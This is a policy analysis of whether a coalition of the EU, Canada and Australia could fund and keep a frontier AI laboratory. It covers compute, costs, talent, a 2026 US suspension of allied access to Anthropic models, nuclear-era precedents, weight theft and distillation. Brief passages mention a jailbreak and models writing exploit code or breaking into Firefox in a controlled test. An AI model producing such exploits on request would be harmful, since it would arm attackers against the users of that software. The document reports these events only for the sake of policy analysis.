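About 72 per cent of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 processors, so the remaining 18 per cent, shared by all other countries, may be equivalent to about 3 million.

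This is far more than the 79,000 that Abecassis and colleagues gave for the G7 countries other than the United States. They used a list of known clusters, which includes a total of only 1.4 million H100 equivalents for the United States, China and the other G7 countries. The list probably misses most of the chips in every country.

Three million H100 equivalents would be plenty for a frontier laboratory, but no coalition could use them all, because they are spread across Europe, the Gulf, India and East Asia, and American companies own many of them. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Training is even more concentrated. Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing used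 to train frontier models.

Brookings reports that the same five companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. A coalition could spend less because it only has to match one leading laboratory, and most of the world's AI computing is used for work outside those laboratories. Leicht estimates that matching one would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year.

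The computing power needed to reach the frontier is also rising. The computing power that the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued for three years, quarterly additions would be about 16 times larger, and an order that is large by today's standards would be small by the time it arrived. But Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last. The leading laboratories have expanded faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it, and worldwide spending is already close to $1 trillion a year. Once they have most of the chips, they can grow only as fast as chip production does, and that slowdown would help latecomers more than any subsidy.

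Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing at about 5 per cent in 2031, roughly what it is now. Because the world total is growing so fast, that share would amount to 21 gigawatts. Leicht's project would need 5 or 6. Europe will probably have enough chips for a frontier laboratory within five years, but it would have to commit about a quarter of them to a single project.

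### What EFAI's GPU hours could train

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is far below that scale. Its governments plan to supply 100 million GPU hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. The Élysée communiqué does not specify which chips.

Suppose the chips are H100s. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and a well-run job achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14. One chip does 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so 100 million chip-hours yield about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

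Companies rarely disclose the size of their newest training runs, so a comparison has to start from their cost. Abecassis and colleagues use Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, as their baseline. It cost about $480 million to train, including hardware and electricity but not staff. At $2 for an hour on one chip, that pays for 240 million hours. The table uses the same price and chip speed throughout.

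| | Chip-hours, in millions | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI's allowance for one year | 100 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4, at $480 million | 240 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Leading run of 2026 as the Blueprint projected it, at $1.1 billion | 550 | 7.9 × 10^26 |
| Leading run of 2026 as Amodei predicted it, at $5–10 billion | 2,500–5,000 | 3.6–7.2 × 10^27 |
| Seven EU gigafactories for one year | 6,132 | 8.8 × 10^27 |

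EFAI's annual allowance is about 40 per cent of what training Grok 4 took, and between 2 and 4 per cent of the run that Amodei expected for 2026. The $2 price could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Newer chips might double EFAI's total and older ones might cut it by two thirds, but none of these changes would bring it up to the current frontier.

In practice, EFAI would have less than this for any one model, because researchers use a lot of computing on experiments before the final run. If a third of the year's hours were left for that run, it would use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At $2 an hour, the whole year's allowance is worth $200 million. According to Leicht, Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster, so the allowance would cover about five days of that rent.

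### The seven gigafactories

The EU's planned gigafactories are a much more serious prospect. Seven sites with 100,000 chips each would provide about 6.1 billion chip-hours a year (7 × 100,000 × 8,760). This is 61 times EFAI's allowance and, at H100 speed, about 8.8 × 10^27 FLOP. The chips are supposed to be cutting-edge, so the total could be at least twice as high. Even a quarter of that annual compute would allow a training run of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is respectable by 2026 standards.

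That calculation assumes companies build all seven sites, fill them with chips, keep them running all year and use them for one purpose. The last assumption is the least realistic, because the EU is inviting private firms to bid, and those firms will want paying customers, most of whom won't be training frontier models. Splitting one training run across seven sites would also make it somewhat less efficient.

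The funding is uncertain too. *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the EU is offering €10 billion and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. Brookings describes the €10 billion as a maximum, down from an original ambition of €20 billion, with roughly half coming from Brussels and the rest from national governments. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) puts the amount committed at about €1 billion. These reports are compatible if €10 billion is what governments may eventually pay and €1 billion is what they have promised so far.

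Even the full €30 billion might not be enough. Leicht's estimate for chips and secure data centres works out at $92,000 to $100,000 per chip. At that price, €30 billion would pay for about 350,000 chips, half the number planned. Leicht warns that these estimates could be far off. Plainer data centres with cheaper chips would cost less but be less capable.

The gigafactories will probably open too late for the schedule some officials have in mind. On 30 November 2026, the EU's envoy for industrial AI gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). A site approved at the start of 2027 would open at the start of 2029 if Europeans built as fast as Americans, and later at Germany's usual pace. If the cost of the leading run keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, as the Blueprint assumes, it will be about 14 times its 2026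 level by 2029. Based on the Blueprint's lower estimate for 2026, the 2029 run would occupy all seven sites for more than a year if their chips ran at H100 speed.

The coalition would still be buying American chips, and the US government could stop the sales. Electricity for its data centres can also cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States or China, but this is a smaller problem because chips and servers make up most of a data centre's cost.

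### Whether governments could pay more

The EU, Canada and Australia, which Leicht thinks are the most likely to join, could afford $125 billion a year, roughly half a per cent of their combined GDP. Leicht compares the total with the special debt packages that countries like Germany have taken on, and points out that a coalition would spread it over many more taxpayers.

Getting the countries to agree is harder. Brookings proposes a European Strategic AI Bond and argues that the obstacles to borrowing on this scale are legal and political, not financial. All EU members have to approve the long-term budget, and national parliaments have to ratify new sources of revenue. Opponents would probably challenge the legal basis for common borrowing in court. The EU is also due to start repaying its pandemic debt in 2028, midway through the period when the laboratory would need most of its money.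 These procedures have no exception for an AI race, and if a coalition spent two years on them, reaching the frontier would cost much more by the end.

### Researchers and unpublished methods

Some companies with enormous budgets have failed to stay at the frontier. Meta offered top researchers very large pay packages, and its laboratory is still struggling. xAI built one of the largest clusters in the world and now rents it to a competitor. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, yet its Gemini 4 Argon model was still behind the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI when it was released in October 2026. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the model was still the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. A coalition that bought enough chips would be in Meta's position at best, and it would not have Meta's engineers.

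The Blueprint's answer is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This number is hard to use because it includes researchers from those countries who have settled permanently in the United States. The list also includes only people who labeled their Google Scholar profile "machine learning", which many engineers at the leading companies have no reason to do.

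The figure does show that citizenship isn't the obstacle. Many of the best researchers come from countries that would be in the coalition, and some would probably return for a good enough project. Leicht budgets $5 million to $8 million a year for each of about 150 senior researchers. He also budgets at least $10 billion to compensate recruits for the shares they would forfeit by leaving American companies, because a public laboratory can't offer them the prospect of a lucrative stock-market listing.

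A more useful count would cover citizens of coalition members who have recently worked on training a frontier model and would accept a job offer. Nobody has published such a count. South Korea shows that skilled teams exist outside the United States and China. Its developers produced eight of the models that Epoch AI classed as notable in 2025, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China. But Brookings judges that the Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones.

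The coalition can't simply license the knowledge it lacks. Abecassis and colleagues explain that AI companies protect their methods mainly as trade secrets, because a patent would have to describe them. The remaining option is to hire people who know these methods, which Leicht expects to become less effective.

### Customers

American laboratories also have revenue from customers, which a coalition would lack. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). That annual revenue is nearly as much as Leicht's project would cost taxpayers.

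The companies spend a large part of their revenue on running their models, but that revenue also helps them persuade investors to fund the next generation. A new coalition laboratory would have no such income, and Leicht expects a frontier model to stay competitive for only about three months. Governments that paid $500 billion to catch up would have to keep paying for new models until revenue from customers covered the cost.

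A coalition behind the frontier would struggle to win those customers. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology has fallen. This benefits AI users, but a laboratory that reaches last year's level has to compete with others that already sell the same performance for very little.

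### When AI does the research

Leicht considers access to AI agents the hardest part of recruiting. Stewart reports that agents already write and run much of the code at the leading laboratories, and that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising fast. A new laboratory would have to buy access to agents from the companies it hoped to catch up with. Anthropic has restricted the use of its most advanced models for developing rival frontier models. Leicht hopes that another American company will sell access.

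A simple model estimates how far behind the coalition would be if it got only weaker agents than the leader's. In the model, AI makes the leader's research s times as fast as unaided research and the coalition's r times as fast, where r is less than s. If the coalition starts D months of unaided work behind, the gap after t months is D + (s − r)t months of unaided work. Dividing this gap by s gives the lag in calendar time, which is how long ago the leader was where the coalition is now.

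Suppose the coalition starts behind by six months of research at the speed possible without AI (D = 6). AI makes the leader's researchers twice as fast (s = 2) and the coalition's 50 per cent faster (r = 1.5). At the leader's speed, the coalition starts three months behind, and the gap grows to six months after one year and nine after two. To catch up, the coalition would need r to be larger than s, through better ideas or by copying what the leader has already found.

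The assumption that s and r stay constant is too optimistic about the coalition's chances if each new AI model speeds up research more than the last. In other ways the calculation is too pessimistic. A good open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public one, so the coalition could run capable agents on its own chips without anyone's permission. Agents also can't speed up an experiment that is waiting for chips, which limits the leader's advantage as Sotala's formula describes, but this affects a laboratory with fewer chips even more.

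The evidence so far does not clearly favour either side. Open-weight models have stayed two to six months behind the leaders since 2024, and the gap has not obviously widened even as AI has done a growing share of the leaders' research. But the Chinese companies that build the best open-weight models have much more computing power than EFAI will have, and they may also learn from American models through distillation. The comparison also leaves out American companies' unreleased models, where a growing lead would appear first.

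### How much a lag of some months matters

A lag of a few months hardly matters for most of the economy, because a hospital or a factory takes longer than that to change how it works, but it does matter in cyber security. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model six or seven months behind the best closed models in this field, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users.

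This result supports both positions. A laboratory half a year behind could give its members a capability that any intelligence agency would want. But a government with the best models could have found many of the same flaws months earlier and repaired or exploited them. A fixed lag also becomes more serious as progress speeds up, and a coalition must set its budget before it knows which of Carnegie's scenarios it is in.

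### Whether a new design could avoid the cost

EFAI and the Blueprint both express the hope that better ideas can replace some of the money, and good evidence supports this. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) than Grok 4. According to Stanford HAI, it gets comparable results on several benchmarks because its developers selected and cleaned their training data carefully. Parameter count is not the same as training cost, though, and a model that matches another on several benchmarks can still be worse at most work.

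OLMo also shows how to match a level of capability that another developer has already reached. Catching up in this way gets cheaper every year, while being first to a new level gets more expensive. A coalition that will accept last year's frontier can probably afford to build it, and may be able to download it for free. To reach this year's frontier with little money, it would need a method that the richer laboratories lack.

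EFAI's yearly allowance is a twenty-fifth of the cost of a $5 billion training run, so its researchers would have to make training 25 times as efficient to match one. Training ordinarily becomes about three times as efficient each year, so EFAI's methods would need to be about three years ahead of everyone else's, and stay ahead while it publishes its results. With the gigafactories, a coalition could match such a run without any such advance. New designs are a reasonable use of a small budget, but they are much more likely to succeed if the laboratory also has enough chips to try them at scale.

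### What would settle the question

A fairly cheap experiment would show whether Europe lacks money or know-how. EFAI could spend most of one year's allowance on training one conventional language model, without distilling from a stronger one, and compare it with open-weight models whose developers have published enough to estimate their training compute. If the European model was as good as others trained with about 10^26 FLOP, the team would have shown that it can train a model well, and more chips would probably bring it closer to the frontier. If it was much worse, spending $500 billion on chips would be premature.

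Full proof would take longer, because a coalition laboratory would have to produce a model no more than about three months behind the best public one, and then do the same with the next generation. The first success might depend on secrets that newly hired engineers brought with them, but a second would show that the laboratory could keep up while its competitors used stronger AI in their research. If a laboratory with a million modern chips and experienced engineers was still a year behind after two generations, that would be strong evidence that latecomers can't reach the frontier by spending money.

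## Would a shared lead stay shared, and stay inside the coalition?

A coalition that reached the frontier, or started there because the United States belonged to it, could still lose its shared lead. Its strongest member could take the lead for itself (exclusion), or outsiders could get the same capabilities by theft or imitation (leakage). Fear of leakage can also cause exclusion, because a government worried about leaks may stop sharing with its allies as well as its rivals.

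### The suspension of June 2026

No group of governments owns a frontier model, so nobody has tested exclusion directly. The closest case came in June 2026, when the US government suspended its allies' access to an American company's best models.

Until then, Anthropic had been widening access. In April it gave about 50 partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their code before attackers had similar tools. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June the company extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new organisations worked in fields such as power, water, health care and communications. The countries included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according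 to a Financial Times list relayed in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards against misuse, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told the company in a letter that it needed a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

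The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It took effect on arrival, at 5.21 p.m. Washington time. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

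Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller account. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same with other models, and all of them could write that code, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the government cut off its allies over an ability they could already get from a freely available Chinese model.

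Lutnick relied on existing law. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule meant to keep goods and technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had used either to require a licence for every foreigner regardless of country or purpose. The Commerce Department had also advised companies since 2009 that using software over the internet, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore describes the legal basis as novel and uncertain. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

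Few people had to agree before the order went out. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign researchers could not lawfully use their company's best models without a licence. A similar order could shut foreign scientists out of a joint laboratory in the United States, unless American law protected them.

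The government relaxed the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions, all of them American, as reported in The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised the US government earlier access to new models, computing power for research and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, but its announcement included no such promises to other governments.

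In the same period, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. It did this at the government's request, without a formal order. OpenAI objected to making this a permanent practice in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), partly because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and partners abroad. The general release followed on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

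### How the allies reacted

Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain lost access to Fable 5 even though its AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before the launch. Hospitals and financial firms that had built Fable 5 into their work lost it without warning.

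The order dominated discussion of AI at the G7 summit in France the following week. Newsday (2026) reported that President Macron welcomed the American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist". He argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could switch it off at any moment, and said that France would invest more in its own AI industry as insurance. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis because so much infrastructure depended on one provider. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for broad access to American models, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

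Several governments also proposed the "trusted partners" scheme to Lutnick at the summit's opening (The Next Web, *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*). Either countries or companies could qualify (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). This would improve on a ban that treated Canada like Russia, but Washington would presumably decide who could be trusted, and a partner could lose that status as quickly as it gained it.

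The European Union had more reason than most to feel misled. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the order removed that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after Anthropic had released its successor, Mythos 5.1.

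There is little sign that the allies' protests ended the suspension. American customers had also lost access to the models, and more than 170 technology executives had signed an open letter against the curbs. People close to the discussions expected Trump to lift the restriction for everyone, if at all, rather than exempt particular countries. The government began restoring access after Anthropic had fixed the reported problem, starting with American organisations.

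In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, although comparable American bodies did get it, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The newspaper described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not explain the decision. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House then asked both companies to let the United States review new models before British testers saw them. The White House has since withdrawn that request, according to The Telegraph.

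| Restriction | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for foreign access to Fable 5 | 12 June | 30 June |
| Licences for foreign access to Mythos 5 | 12 June | Eased on 26 June for selected US organisations, lifted on 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 limited to selected partners | 26 June | 9 July |
| Request to keep new models from British testers until a US review | Reported on 25 September | Reversal reported on 11 October |

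The last date comes from The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The government relented within weeks in every case. This is somewhat reassuring for allies that use AI for ordinary work, but a foreign ministry or a power company could still have lost its best tools at any point that summer, with no say in when they would return.

The case is limited evidence about coalitions. The allies were customers, so Washington broke no agreement to share ownership. Americans lost access too, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell users apart. A treaty partner with votes and money in the project would have a much stronger claim, as Britain did to another technology 80 years earlier.

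### The Quebec Agreement and the McMahon Act

Britain was ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research in 1940 and 1941. A British committee concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in time to affect the war. President Roosevelt proposed a joint effort that autumn, but the British responded coolly, partly because they thought they had more to give than to gain. By the end of 1942 the American project had overtaken theirs, and the Americans sharply reduced what they shared with Britain.

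Roosevelt and Winston Churchill restored cooperation in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. The two countries agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the joint work. In return, Churchill let the US president decide what commercial benefits Britain should get after the war. About two dozen scientists from the British mission went to Los Alamos, where the Americans were designing the bomb. In September 1944 the two leaders also agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it.

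Britain therefore had a signed agreement, seats on the committee and a veto over the bomb's use. But Roosevelt and Churchill had kept their agreements secret, even from Congress. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and American officials could not find their copy of the 1944 agreement because somebody had misfiled it. When senators drafted a law on atomic energy in early 1946, most did not know what Roosevelt had promised. They knew, however, that Canada had just exposed a Soviet spy ring whose sources included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the atomic project there.

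The law became known as the McMahon Act, after the senator who sponsored it. From August 1946 it prevented the US government from sharing nuclear weapons secrets with any foreign country, including Britain. Senator McMahon later told Churchill that there would have been no such act if Congress had seen the Quebec Agreement.

The United States needed uranium, and Britain still had a claim to half of the best ore, which came from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 the two countries and Canada agreed that the United States would get all the Congo's ore for two years. Britain gave up its veto over the use of the bomb and received information on a short list of subjects that did not include weapon design. Britain's control of a chokepoint had secured it a limited exchange, but the United States, as the leader, still came out of the negotiation with more control than before.

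Full cooperation returned only after Britain had developed the technology itself. The British government decided in January 1947 to build a bomb and tested one in October 1952. In November 1957 it successfully tested a hydrogen bomb, a month after the Soviet launch of Sputnik had alarmed Washington. Congress then allowed the US government to share weapons information with allies that had made substantial progress on their own. The two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958, after 12 years in which Britain had received almost none of this information from the United States.

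This history supports the argument for a joint laboratory without the United States, since Britain's own bomb made it worth cooperating with again. But Britain could catch up slowly because a bomb designed in 1952 was still useful in 1958. A model that took six years to match today's frontier would provide almost no bargaining power.

The precedent also shows that a promise by one branch of government is weak. Congress ended the wartime partnership without knowing what the president had agreed to, and in 2026 an executive branch official cut off the allies without asking Congress. A public treaty approved by the Senate would protect a coalition better, but not completely, because Congress can override a treaty in American law with a later statute.

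### When the strongest member would stay

Economists who study cartels and environmental treaties call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. For a shared lead in AI, the strongest member is the hardest to satisfy, because it could do most of the development work alone.

The following illustration shows what would keep it in. Let the lead be worth 1 to the strongest member if it went ahead alone and nobody obstructed it. The allies add g to this with their chips, money and researchers, so the joint net value is 1 + g. The leader is entitled to a share s of the total. If it leaves, the allies withhold supplies and destroy a part d of its solo value. The leader does at least as well by staying if

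s(1 + g) ≥ 1 − d.

MacAskill's plan would give the United States 52 per cent of the project, so let s = 0.52. Suppose the allies increase the value by a fifth, so g = 0.2. Staying is then worth 0.52 × 1.2 = 0.624 to the leader. Leaving is worth 1 − d, so to keep the leader in, the allies must be able to destroy at least 37.6 per cent of what it could get alone.

The same condition limits how much the allies can claim without the leader leaving. Rearranging the formula shows that their part of the joint value, (1 − s)(1 + g), can't be more than g + d, which is what they add plus what they could destroy. If they had no way to hurt a leader that left, d would be zero and they could claim only the 0.2 that they add. That is a sixth of the total, so the leader would want at least 83 per cent of it in order to stay.

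| What the allies add (g) | Damage they must be able to do if the leader's share is 52% | If its share is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.376 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | None |
| 1 | None | None |

If the allies doubled the value of the project, the leader would stay in the coalition for only a 52 per cent share, even without a threat. Doubling the value is plausible while the leader is short of chips and electricity, but much less plausible once it has enough of both and its AI does most of the research.

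### Why the threat weakens after delivery

Allies that supply chips can threaten to withhold only those they have not yet delivered. Suppose the leader's stock of chips would grow 2.5-fold a year with allied supplies, which is close to the recent growth rate of the computing power added worldwide each quarter. Suppose also that the allies could stop all new chips on the day the leader left. If the leader still needed t years to secure its advantage, by then it would have only 1/2.5^t of the computing power it would otherwise have had. If the value of its lead is proportional to its computing power, the fraction of that value lost is d = 1 − 1/2.5^t.

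| Time the leader still needs | Part of its solo value that the allies could destroy (d) |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.20 |
| 6 months | 0.37 |
| 1 year | 0.60 |
| 2 years | 0.84 |

With a 52 per cent share and g = 0.2, the allies need a d of 0.376. They therefore have enough leverage only if the leader keeps needing more chips for more than six months. A government that expects takeoff to last ten years has good reason to keep its suppliers happy, but one that has just filled its data centres and expects takeoff to last three months has much less reason to.

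In practice, the threat would probably take effect more slowly than this. Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, would not be a founder of MacAskill's project, and a ban on selling ASML's machines would take years to have its full effect. A ban on South Korean memory would work sooner, since every advanced AI chip needs it.

Some losses would not depend on deliveries. Foreign customers could stop buying, as Macron warned, and foreign researchers could leave. The leader might also need its allies for military bases, intelligence or other purposes unrelated to AI. All of these raise d. But a leader that expects AI to transform its economy and armed forces within months may not worry much about losing sales in countries like France the next year.

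The coalition could keep its leverage longer by delivering chips in small batches, so that the leader always needed the next one. This would delay the project and reduce g, and a leader racing China would resist it. The allies could instead demand more of their benefits early, such as copies of the weights as each model is finished. Technical locks on the chips or the weights might preserve some leverage after delivery, if they could withstand a determined attempt to remove them.

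The formula leaves out how much the leader values control. A government may want the last word on a dangerous technology even if sharing would make it richer, though it may also value its reputation for keeping promises. It could also withdraw in practice while still attending the coalition's meetings, by refusing export licences, passing another McMahon Act or nationalising the laboratory that trains the models.

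Smaller members also have to gain from staying. An ally could instead leave and use the best open-weight model, which costs little while the frontier premium is small. A chip supplier could also sell to both sides. Outsiders can affect stability too, because a country that would gain by joining but is shut out, as China was from the early entente, has a reason to take what the members won't sell it.

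### Spies and shared copies

Every new partner adds people and buildings that a foreign intelligence service can target, and makes each member rely on the others' security checks. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, reached Los Alamos with the British mission, and the Americans accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted him. Excluding Britain from the start would not have kept the bomb secret, because two Americans at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also spied for the Soviet Union.

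The McMahon Act came too late to stop the leak. The Soviet Union had obtained the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945 and tested a close copy in August 1949, three years before Britain's first test, so American policy had delayed Britain longer than it delayed the Soviet Union. Fuchs's confession in January 1950 then helped end talks about closer cooperation with Britain.

The risk that an AI model is stolen depends more on the number of complete copies of its weights than on the number of coalition members. Suppose a spy service has an independent 2 per cent chance each year of stealing any given copy. Over five years, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of stealing a single copy. If nine governments each held one, its chance of getting at least one would be about 60 per cent. Dividing an encrypted file among the members would avoid most of this increase, because the thief would need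 several parts. But each data centre that ran the model would have a working copy in its chips' memory.

Two early leaks came through people who had received weights legitimately. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models. Neither company had guarded the weights like a military secret, so these cases are weak evidence about a coalition that did. They do show that one careless or disloyal recipient can leak the weights, and that nobody can recall them afterwards.

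A thief also needs chips, and China has much less computing power than the United States. A Chinese laboratory with stolen weights could study the model and match the leader's quality for a while, but it could run far fewer copies and would have fewer chips for training the next model. If millions of AI agents were doing the leader's research, the difference in the number of copies could decide who stayed ahead.

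### Distillation

Outsiders can also distil a model instead of stealing it. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters.

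The Chinese defence is partly right. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the practice is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from distilling their models to build competing ones. Distillation's effect on the gap between Chinese and American models is hard to measure. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap is narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

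A coalition would find it hard to stop distillation because the coalition's purpose is to give more countries access. A Chinese company could open accounts through a reseller in a member country, or hire a local firm to query the model. Developers can look for suspicious patterns of use, and members could warn one another about them. But a strict filter would also block some honest customers. Anthropic's new safeguard against jailbreaks, for example, flagged more harmless programming requests.

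Distillation could also give Washington a legal reason to restrict its allies' access to models. A Harvard Law Review essay predicts that the Commerce Department will argue that giving a user access to a model releases the technology, because the user could distil it. According to the essay, this argument is unconvincing because export rules generally don't treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as a release. But if a court accepted it, the government could treat an allied hospital's subscription as an export that needed a licence.

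Distilling a model requires access to it, so the coalition could prevent distillation of its strongest model by using it only inside the laboratory, for example to help build the next one. This would protect the lead best when AI was improving fastest. But the members would have to trust the laboratory's host even more, because they would not be using the model themselves and might not know how good it was.

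### How long the lead lasts

Outsiders have caught up with published models quickly, through some mix of distillation, open research and their own ideas. In Raschka's and Barry's comparisons, the lag was three to seven months, depending on the skill. When Anthropic extended Project Glasswing in June, it forecast that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards.

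These figures measure how long outsiders take to match an ability that the leaders have already released. By then the leaders have advanced further, so an outsider that is always three months behind never takes the lead. But the short lag is a serious problem for a coalition that hopes to offer access in return for good behaviour, because outsiders can get much the same benefits by waiting.

Chatham House doubts that tighter restrictions on valuable models will fully prevent them from spreading. It also argues that cutting off allied governments and safety institutes weakens their ability to prepare for a shared crisis. For example, the suspension kept Mythos 5 from foreign defenders who were looking for flaws in important software for nearly three weeks, while attackers could still use other models that were only somewhat weaker.

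### Which failure is more likely

Leakage is more common, and in a slow takeoff it is almost certain. Since 2024, outsiders have been matching released models within months, and a coalition with more customers and more copies of the weights would have more ways to lose its secrets. But the damage would be limited, because members would keep their own models and most of the chips, and would still be ahead in whatever they had not yet released.

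Exclusion is more likely to end a shared lead if takeoff is fast. The 2026 restrictions show that the US government can cut off its allies in a day, over a problem that the developer considered minor and without consultation among agencies. It restored access within weeks, but American companies were losing business and the government gained little by keeping the restrictions. In a fast takeoff, the government might gain a great deal from excluding allies, and their power to withhold chips would give them less leverage. The leader could then secure its advantage within a few months, before an outsider could catch up by distillation.

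This judgement depends on two episodes, both involving the United States, and in one of them the allies were only customers. It also assumes that one member is much stronger than the others. A coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia would have no such member at the start, since none of them could build a frontier model alone. A member could become dominant if the coalition put most of its chips in one country, because that country's government would control the buildings, the electricity and the export licences.

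## Who would be admitted, who would get access and who could switch it off

Coalition members can reduce the risks of exclusion and leakage through the rules they agree at the start. Those rules also have to restrain the project itself. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a successful global AI project could become powerful compared with any single participating country.

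### Tests for admission

Proposals and existing schemes use at least six tests for membership. These tests give very different results for Taiwan, India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and China, all of which matter to AI.

| Test | Taiwan | India | UAE | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive elections | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Membership of the Five Eyes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
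| Essential supplier of advanced chips or the tools to make them | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Money to invest | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
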